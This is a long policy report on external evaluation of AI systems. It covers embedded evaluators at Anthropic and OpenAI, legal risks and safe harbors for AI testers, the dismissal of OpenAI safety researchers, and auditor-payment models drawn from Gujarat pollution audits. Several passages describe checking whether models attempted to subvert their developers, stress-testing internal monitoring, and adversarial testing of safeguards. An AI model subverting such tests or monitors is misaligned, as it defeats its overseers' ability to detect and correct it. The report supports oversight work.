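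Requiring the company to confirm an employee's statement before an evaluator publishes it guards against error, since employees can be wrong or know only part of the story, and an evaluator should not present a rumor as a finding. But the rule also gives the company more control over what is published when the evaluator has little access to records. An evaluator who can search all the test logs hardly needs the company's confirmation, while one who sees only selected logs may have no other way to publish what an engineer said about, for example, how many times a test was run. If the company refuses to confirm the number, readers may become suspicious, but they still won't know what it was.

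### What a review of Anthropic's risk claims can establish

METR also reviews Anthropic's own statements about the risks of its models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. On October 20, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and on November 5 it published a review of the section on automated research.

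A tester can measure a detector's accuracy by running 400 texts through it and counting the errors. METR could not measure the risk of a catastrophe this way, because there are no repeated trials to observe, so it had to judge Anthropic's reasoning. A "best guess" of this kind has no confidence interval, and it depends partly on honest answers from the developer. In a 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith on many points and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. Employee-like access should help, since evaluators can look up some of the answers themselves. Even a favorable review can go out of date as models improve. METR also warned in 2025 that techniques like those in the report would no longer be enough once AI systems could subvert tests or safeguards.

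### Whether the access is really employee-like

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the September pledges than OpenAI's. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of credible partners but points out that the company presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

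Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Pre-approval makes this harder because Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee, even one who wants to raise a problem discreetly. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, accused the company of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise."

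OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

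Narrow projects can produce useful results. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But a narrow search is much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. To show that no model has tried to subvert its developer anywhere in the company, an evaluator would need to see nearly everything, or at least a random sample of it.

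Gyges objects to Anthropic's choice of METR, arguing that METR would not meet the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. In its November report, METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, which is some sign that METR will publish things that are awkward for Anthropic. But Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority because its commitment is voluntary, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

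### The dispute over Apollo's assignment

In early December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that Apollo might be unable to answer the questions it came to investigate, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was acting as if the job covered only "one part of one model's training." Apollo had accepted the terms for the pilot but had already said they did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

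EconoTimes doesn't report a direct reply from OpenAI to Meinke. In its November announcement, OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints and to "relevant" training data for the first stage of a two-stage assessment, along with staff support and computing power. Apollo also mentioned "scoped rules of access" in its own announcement. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it never offered Apollo unrestricted access and that the rest of the work belongs to a later stage.

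Even so, the scope Meinke describes doesn't match the claims the two sides announced. One of the four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Records from one part of one model's training can't show whether that is true, because internal use is a different activity and may involve other models. Nightingale's researchers also think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

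Apollo can at least publish a list of the questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI doesn't widen the scope, that list may be the most informative part of the report. Readers should be wary of any summary that includes only the statement that Apollo "found no subversion," since that could mean either that the models behaved well or that Apollo saw very little of what they did.

### What would carry over to accuracy claims

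The main argument for putting safety evaluators inside a company doesn't apply to most accuracy claims. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. But customers use the final version, so it is usually the right one to test for an accuracy claim.

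Working inside a company also takes more labor than testing its product from outside. Apollo's pilot will take six people four months, whereas one person with a paid account can run 400 texts through a detector in an afternoon. Other testers can repeat the detector test, but they can't repeat a study of confidential records. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

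Inside access is worthwhile when a claim depends on records that outsiders can't see. For example, a company might claim 98 percent accuracy because its own staff scored 980 of 1,000 confidential test cases as correct. One embedded tester could regrade a random 100 of those 980 within days. If 5 of the 100 were really wrong and the rest are similar, about 49 of the 980 were wrong, and the true accuracy on the company's test was about 93 percent. The 95 percent interval for the share of the 980 that were wrongly scored is about 2 to 11 percent, which puts the accuracy between about 87 and 96 percent. Both estimates assume that the 20 cases the company marked wrong really were wrong.

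This calculation works only if the tester chooses the 100 cases from the complete records. If the company chooses, it can hand over cases it knows are correct. Transluce's agreement has this weakness because it covers only "select" internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more.

Several contract terms from the pilots would help even testers who work entirely outside the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. This suits accuracy claims better than safety claims, since an accuracy claim can have a number and a pass mark. Other testers could also easily copy Transluce's promise to report which access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce plans to document its working conditions with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If accuracy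 testers did the same, readers could compare the conditions of different tests.

An accuracy tester should get stricter limits on what the company can redact than Apollo did. A contract could let the company redact patient records and trade secrets, but not the score, the sample size, the version tested or the number of test runs. Publishing the score wouldn't enable competitors to copy the model.

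In another form of attestation, the tester could ask the company to state in writing how many times it ran the test behind its advertised figure, and publish the answer or the refusal. The answer might be false, but it would be a specific public statement that a former employee or a later audit could contradict.

The limits on publication would also need changing. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models does little harm to customers who can't use those models, but it would be a problem if the company advertised an unreleased model's score. A delay before publication makes sense when an evaluator has found a security hole. Revealing that an accuracy figure is inflated doesn't help attackers, and a long delay gives the company more time to use that figure to sell the product. If the company improves the product before the results are published, the tester can publish the old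 version's score right away and the new version's score after a retest.

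## Legal protection for people who test AI systems

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have contracts that set out what they may see and publish. A researcher who tests a product through an ordinary paid account has only the terms of service, which the company wrote. If such a researcher runs 400 registered texts through an AI-text detector and publishes the finding that it is 93 percent accurate instead of the advertised 98, the company can close the researcher's account the same day and look for grounds to sue. US law offers several, most of which are weak against a plain accuracy test and stronger against adversarial testing, in which someone tries to make a system break its own rules.

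### What an uninvited tester risks

| Risk | Law or contract behind it | Plain accuracy test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Terms of service | Real | High |
| Suit for breach of contract | Terms of service | Possible if the terms ban benchmarking, automated queries or second accounts | Higher, since the terms usually forbid the test itself |
| Computer misuse claim | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Low, unless the tester returns after a ban | Unsettled |
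| Claim for bypassing a technical lock | Digital Millennium Copyright Act, section 1201 | Very low | Possible |
| Defamation or product disparagement suit | State law | Real, and expensive even if the figure is right | Real |
| Trade-secret suit | Defend Trade Secrets Act and state law | Low without confidential access | Higher if the tester extracts hidden instructions or model weights |

A ban is the most likely penalty because a company can impose it without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that the product had a "visual plagiarism problem." Lost subscriptions soon added up to hundreds of dollars,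 and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. The paper withholds the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell whether any followed a plain accuracy test.

A well-intentioned accuracy test can also break a company's rules. To check a claim that a filter catches 99 percent of hate speech, a tester has to send it hate speech, which many usage policies prohibit. Opening a second account to see whether the company gave the tester a special version of the system may break the rules too.

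A company can sue a tester who breaks its terms, but courts usually award only the losses that the breach caused. Clauses that ban publishing benchmark results may not be valid against individuals. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews, and its definition of a review includes a "performance assessment." A researcher who clicked through a vendor's standard terms therefore has a good argument that such a ban is void, though a university that negotiated its own contract probably doesn't.

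The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it an offense to access a computer without authorization and lets the computer's owner sue. A paying customer who types in ordinary texts has authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to access information don't "exceed" their authorization merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A ban can end that authorization. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that a company violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it. A banned tester who opens a new account under another name therefore risks a hacking claim as well as a contract dispute.

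Companies sometimes describe testing as hacking. According to Longpre and colleagues, when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, the company sought dismissal partly by arguing that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model was hacking. That research was closer to adversarial testing, since the newspaper was trying to get the model to reproduce its articles.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to bypass technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A tester who pastes texts into a website does not bypass any such lock. Trade-secret law also poses little risk to testers who see only what every customer sees, because it covers secrets obtained through improper means, such as theft or a broken promise of confidentiality. The risk is greater for embedded evaluators, who have signed such promises.

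The risk of a defamation suit is harder to dismiss, because the researcher has published a statement that could reduce the company's sales. A true statement is not defamatory, but proving its truth in court can take years. In 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* wrote that the sound of instruments from a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room." Bose sued the magazine's publisher. The Supreme Court ruled for the publisher fourteen years after the review, because Bose had not shown that the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

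A later case shows how a tester can lose that protection. *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai "not acceptable" in 1988 after the car tipped up in a swerving test. Suzuki sued, alleging that the testers had changed the course after the car stayed upright on the original one. A federal appeals court found Suzuki's evidence strong enough for a jury, and the two sides settled in 2004. A tester who registered the test plan and pass mark beforehand could answer such an accusation much more easily.

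### How security researchers won protection

People who look for security holes in software faced similar threats for years. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a conference paper on weaknesses in the music industry's copy protection after a letter from the industry suggested it might sue under the DMCA. They presented the paper a few months later. The DMCA lets the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions to section 1201. In 2015 the Librarian granted one for good-faith security research, and later widened it.

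In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The work must involve testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw, and researchers must take care to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The department also said that breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself to justify federal charges, which helps accuracy testers more than the security rule does. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and a later administration can change it.

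Many companies have adopted vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell researchers what they may test and how to report what they find. Some of these policies include a tester safe harbor, a promise not to sue people who follow the rules. IBM (2025), for example, limits its safe harbor to testing or investigating a security flaw. Companies had a reason to agree to these terms, because researchers report flaws privately and give them time, usually 90 days, to fix the flaws before criminals learn of them. Companies have less reason to protect researchers who measure accuracy, because they would usually prefer that nobody published an unfavorable figure.

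### The attempt to extend the copyright exemption to AI

In the 2024 round of copyright exemptions, the Copyright Office rejected researchers' request for an exemption covering "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, such as tests for bias, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as account bans, and not from section 1201. On that view, an exemption would have protected researchers from lawsuits they were unlikely to face, but companies could still have banned their accounts.

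That reasoning is disappointing for the petitioners, but it applies well to accuracy testing, because a plain accuracy test rarely requires bypassing a technical lock. An exemption could still help someone who has to bypass a lock to test software on a device such as a medical scanner.

The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round on June 9. Petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, according to *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), and the Office published its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28. Any resulting exemptions will last three years.

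### Two safe harbors for AI research

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI developers make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to threaten or bring "any legal action" against good-faith researchers who follow the company's disclosure policy. The company would treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of use that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researchers, the company would make it known that they had acted in good faith.

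The second is a technical safe harbor against account suspensions, since researchers need to be able to log in as well as be protected from lawsuits. The company would promise not to limit research just because it goes against the company's interests, and to reinstate accounts that it had wrongly suspended.

Developers need a way to tell real researchers from people who only claim to be, and the paper suggests two. A university, government body or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance and give them access under its own API keys, the codes that identify who is sending queries. That institution would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already does something similar for researchers who want Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the developer could review suspended accounts through a transparent appeals process. The paper acknowledges that advance approval works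 badly if a developer picks only a few partners or leaves out its critics.

In return, researchers would test only systems within the agreed scope, respect users' privacy, avoid causing damage and report vulnerabilities promptly. They would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The paper compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere and found that none offered researchers full protection. The safe harbors it found mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized account access. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process for suspended accounts.

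### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research," but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (the general-purpose models behind many AI products) offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

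The main new offer of legal protection comes from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders for finding security flaws). On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which builds on the safe harbor it introduced for ordinary software in 2022. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026) reports that the new safe harbor also covers research on AI safety and unexpected behavior. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if third parties pursue claims over authorized research. These companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profile to show that they have adopted it.

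HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research," and HackerOne had pushed the department for further guidance. The article names no company that had adopted the framework, and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control of their own programs. OpenAI chooses the members of its testing network through an application process and commissions their work. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good faith as testing for the "sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. It also asks researchers to notify the company before disclosing a vulnerability, though it supports their right to publish once both sides have agreed on timing.

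An accuracy tester doesn't fit that definition, because a wrong answer to an ordinary question isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense. So Anthropic's promises to security researchers don't clearly cover someone who measures how often Claude gets the law right, though that doesn't mean accuracy testing is forbidden.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that both developers and policymakers create "targeted" safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing. Only auditors who follow established best practices would qualify. The protection should also avoid a "liability gap," presumably meaning harm for which nobody has to answer. (A developer safe harbor, which reduces the liability of a developer whose system has passed an independent check, is a separate idea.)

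### How each protection would work for one unwelcome figure

The researcher who found the detector to be 93 percent accurate would get quite different help from each of these arrangements.

| Protection | Is the researcher covered? | Against whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Not as a security researcher, but a breach of terms alone shouldn't lead to charges | Federal prosecutors | Civil suits and bans |
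| Copyright exemption for security research | No, and the researcher has bypassed no lock | Nobody, in this case | Contract, defamation and bans |
| Typical company disclosure policy | Probably not, since a low score isn't a security flaw | The vendor | Almost everything |
| Legal safe harbor of Longpre and colleagues | Probably, if the vendor adopts it | The vendor | Suits by others; a possible 90-day wait |
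| Technical safe harbor of Longpre and colleagues | Probably, if the vendor adopts it | The vendor's account enforcement | Who picks the reviewers |
| HackerOne framework | Only if the vendor has adopted it and authorized this kind of test | The vendor, with support against third parties | A promise not to sue doesn't by itself prevent a ban |
| Targeted safe harbors of Brundage and colleagues | Perhaps, if the test follows best practices | Every vendor, if a legislature enacts them | Who sets the practices, and whether a lone researcher counts as an auditor |

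The proposal by Longpre and colleagues comes closest to protecting this researcher. The company would promise not to take any legal action, including a defamation suit, although the specific waivers mention only hacking law, copyright law and the company's terms. It would also promise not to restrict research because it hurts the company, which is the protection this researcher needs. But the confidentiality rule is meant for security flaws. If it applied to accuracy results, the vendor could advertise 98 percent accuracy for three more months, so a safe harbor for accuracy tests should drop that rule.

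The voluntary proposals also have a practical weakness, because a developer confident in its figures can easily sign up, while a vendor like Workado, which had run no tests of its own, has a strong reason not to. Longpre and colleagues examined only makers of general-purpose models, but most misleading accuracy claims may well come from smaller firms that build on those models and have never heard of a safe harbor.

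None of this protects a careless tester. If a low score comes from the researcher's own labeling errors, the company has a fair complaint, though it should have to show more than an honest mistake to win damages. Until stronger protections exist, researchers can reduce their legal risk by reading the terms before buying, keeping every output, checking the system's apparent errors, and publishing the figure with its confidence interval and date instead of calling the company dishonest. A university lawyer can review the wording before publication. Independent researchers have to pay for that review themselves, and some will probably decide that publishing the figure isn't worth the cost.

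Companies don't always react badly. Thomson Reuters gave Magesh and colleagues more access after their unflattering results, not less.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry that a safe harbor would protect people who misuse their systems. Someone trying to get weapon-making instructions out of a chatbot could claim to be a researcher and complain if the company closed the account. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, and that anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses it. The company could still sue a malicious user, who couldn't later show that they had followed the rules.

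Judging testers by their conduct works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. A court can examine a tester's conduct afterwards, but a company that suspects an attack has to decide within minutes whether to cut off access, and wrongly suspending a researcher until next week does far less harm than letting a real attack continue. Having a university approve the research beforehand solves most of this problem, but it is slower and excludes journalists and independent researchers who have no institution to approve their work.

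The objection has little force against plain accuracy tests, since running 400 blog posts through a text detector doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A developer could promise not to sue or ban anyone who measures its product in ordinary use and publishes the result, and keep a stricter procedure for people who want to break its safeguards. Testing the hate speech filter falls somewhere in between, and the company could reasonably require testers to register that test first.

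A second difficulty is that "good faith" is vague. A rival might pay for a test designed to embarrass a competitor, and a company might call any unwelcome test malicious. Leaving the decision to the company, as Meta and Anthropic did in 2024, protects it from hostile rivals but makes it easier for it to reject unwelcome tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore want the company to give up its sole discretion. For accuracy tests, a reviewer could check fairly concrete things, such as whether the tester registered a plan, disclosed who paid and released the outputs. A rival that did all of this might still produce a sound figure even if its motives were bad, and there seems little reason to keep that figure from customers.

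### Employees who talk to evaluators

A safe harbor for outsiders doesn't protect employees who help them. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

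Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove that access.

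OpenAI says all three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This wording suggests that some of the mishandling did involve that work. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators.

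OpenAI fired three safety researchers after reportedly checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. The company suspected leaks of model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). In a letter dated October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them, and requested answers by November 13 (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026).

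The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has good reason to protect its model designs and to be suspicious when staff discuss work in messages that delete themselves. But the missing messages don't prove that anyone leaked a secret, and without them the three will find it harder to show that they didn't. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, perhaps because that would reveal confidential information or lead to a lawsuit against the company.

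In their joint letter, the three researchers said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give evaluators much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which joined its embedded program in November. The researchers also warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak, which is harder to check. That fear could be reasonable even if the three did break the rules, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't know which conversations with an evaluator are safe.

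The same fear could keep an engineer from telling an accuracy tester about discarded test runs. The law offers the engineer more protection for telling the government. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, bars employers from retaliating against staff who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking to a government agency or a superior. False advertising is illegal, so reporting a misleading accuracy claim could qualify. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither rule clearly covers a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR, so the engineer may be safer going to the FTC.

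Developers and evaluators could provide some of the missing protection in their contracts. They could name the employees who may talk to the evaluator, list the permitted subjects and channels, and give those employees the terms in writing. The developer could also promise to give written reasons before disciplining anyone over such a conversation; Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing.

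## Paying the tester without buying the result

Running 400 texts through a paid account costs little, but grading legal answers by hand or following patients in several hospitals takes months of skilled work. The developer usually has the money to pay for that work, but it also has the most to gain from a good score. The best evidence on how to pay a tester without corrupting the test comes from a study of factory pollution in India.

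### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution on three visits and reported to the state's pollution board. As safeguards, the board certified auditors and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

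By 2009 the board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Of 473 factories in the state's two largest cities, the study randomly put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

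1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

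The colleges also repeated readings at some factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors there. The table combines the main results with particulate (soot and dust) figures from a longer account of the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 6% |
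| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that really were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the particulate limit, when 59 percent did, according to a research summary of the study by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the false reports can't be blamed on a few dishonest firms that the new rules happened to exclude.

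The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### What the experiment can't separate

Every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The new fee was also nearly double the old average, which could have made auditors more careful because they had more to lose. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but that evidence comes from comparing the two years rather than from random assignment.

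There are good reasons to think that random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks depend on each other. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent the readings. Back-checks are weaker if factories choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. The MIT Energy Initiative's *New approach to emissions auditing* also points out that without a fixed fee, an assigned auditor could extort money from the factory.

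An earlier draft, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2012), expresses the auditor's temptation as a formula. Let *V* be the value of the future business that a lenient auditor can expect, Δ*V* the part of it that comes from being known as lenient, and *q* the chance of being caught and struck off. The least a factory must pay for a false report, on top of the normal fee, is

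*qV* − Δ*V*.

Suppose *V* is $100,000 and Δ*V* is $20,000. If the chance of being caught is 1 percent, the formula gives −$19,000, so the auditor would lie without a bribe and even accept a lower fee. If the chance is 30 percent, the factory would have to pay a bribe of at least $10,000 for a false report. Back-checks raise *q*, and random assignment shrinks Δ*V* because a reputation for leniency no longer wins clients.

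More checking doesn't always change behavior, though. In a second experiment, the board's inspectors visited some factories about three times a year instead of 1.4 times. Citations more than doubled, but in the preliminary analysis pollution didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. The longer account suggests that an inspection was still several steps away from a costly penalty. The estimated effect on pollution was about half that of the audit reform, so the extra visits may have helped a little.

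Duflo and colleagues estimate that the audit reform cost an extra $580 or so per factory per year, including $180 for back-checks. They warn that the results may not apply to other countries or industries. Gujarat's board could cut off a factory's water and electricity, and no AI tester is backed by a regulator with comparable power. The findings about the auditors seem more likely to apply to AI testing than the fall in pollution does, since an AI evaluator that wants repeat business faces much the same temptation as the auditors did.

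### Credit ratings and crash tests

A company or bank that issues a bond usually pays a rating agency to judge how likely the issuer is to repay. The issuer can also choose the agency, so one that is too strict may lose the next job. According to International Monetary Fund figures that Duflo and colleagues cite, 80 percent of the collateralized debt obligations (bundles of loans sold as securities) that Standard & Poor's rated AAA from 2005 to 2007 had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009.

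Bad forecasts of house prices could explain much of that. But they also cite two studies that point to the payments. One found that an agency's team for monitoring existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than its team for new business. The other found that ratings from an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

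Having investors pay would remove the issuer's influence, but some investors also like generous ratings, because their rules allow them to hold only highly rated bonds. A cheaper reform is to make payment independent of the result. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which the agencies would collect fees up front. This helps because an agency that gets part of its fee after the rating has more reason to inflate the rating.

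Car insurers pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crash tests, and they lose money when a car that scored well injures its passengers. They want fewer and cheaper claims, which mostly requires accurate ratings. Carmakers can't dismiss the institute, although they can tune their cars to the test.

This model could suit some AI products. A company that insures lawyers against malpractice claims loses money when a research tool invents a case, so it has a reason to pay for an honest test. The model suits text detectors less well, because most of the harm from a wrong flag falls on the accused writer, who has no insurance against it.

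The table compares these arrangements with METR's work inside Anthropic.

| | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Factory | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random draw | Central pool | Pollution board, but not the factory | Engineering colleges |
| Issuer-paid rating | Issuer | Issuer | Issuer, by going elsewhere next time | Securities regulators |
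| Insurer-funded crash test | The institute picks the cars itself | Insurers | Insurers | Anyone with crash or claims data |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Readers, who see only part of the evidence |

### How AI evaluators are paid

METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, plus a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. This strict rule costs METR money it could use for hiring. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that METR has to compete with the leading companies on pay because it needs staff who might otherwise work there.

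METR accepts a significant amount of free model use from AI companies. This can influence a tester as a fee can, especially if the company can withdraw it after an unwelcome result. Accuracy testers can often avoid the problem by paying for their own use, since the more expensive of the two CORE-Bench runs of Claude Opus 4.5 cost only $169. If a test costs far more, the company could grant a fixed amount of free use in advance and give up the right to withdraw it.

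Transluce relies on both donations and earned revenue. *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* says that earned revenue makes up about 20 percent of its funding and that Transluce wants to grow this into a sustainable business. Donations are meant to let it put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it. In their letter, Transluce's founders argue that AI companies can't be the main judges of their own systems' safety because of their commercial interests. If AI companies become Transluce's main customers, Transluce will face a milder form of the same conflict.

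Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work. That is reasonable, because a field that relies on volunteers and donations will probably test too few products. Gujarat's new rules also raised auditors' pay, but the factory no longer controlled the payment.

Low fees can also drive out good auditors. In Gujarat, many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or stopped auditing because they couldn't do honest work at the going price. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that in AI, too, credible rules protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

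Owning shares in a developer creates a more direct conflict of interest than receiving fees from it. An evaluator with $200,000 of stock would lose $10,000 if a critical report lowered the price by 5 percent. Anthropic's rule against equity for its outside evaluators addresses that conflict, but its condition that they not depend on the company is harder to apply. Accenture, one of the evaluators, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help business customers adopt Claude. Accenture is large enough to survive without that work, but the people who run the partnership may still care how Accenture's evaluation turns out.

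*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. If each developer chooses, pays and can replace its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old rules.

### Ties to effective altruism and to AI companies

Evaluators can also have personal ties to the people they evaluate. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the top AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a major danger.

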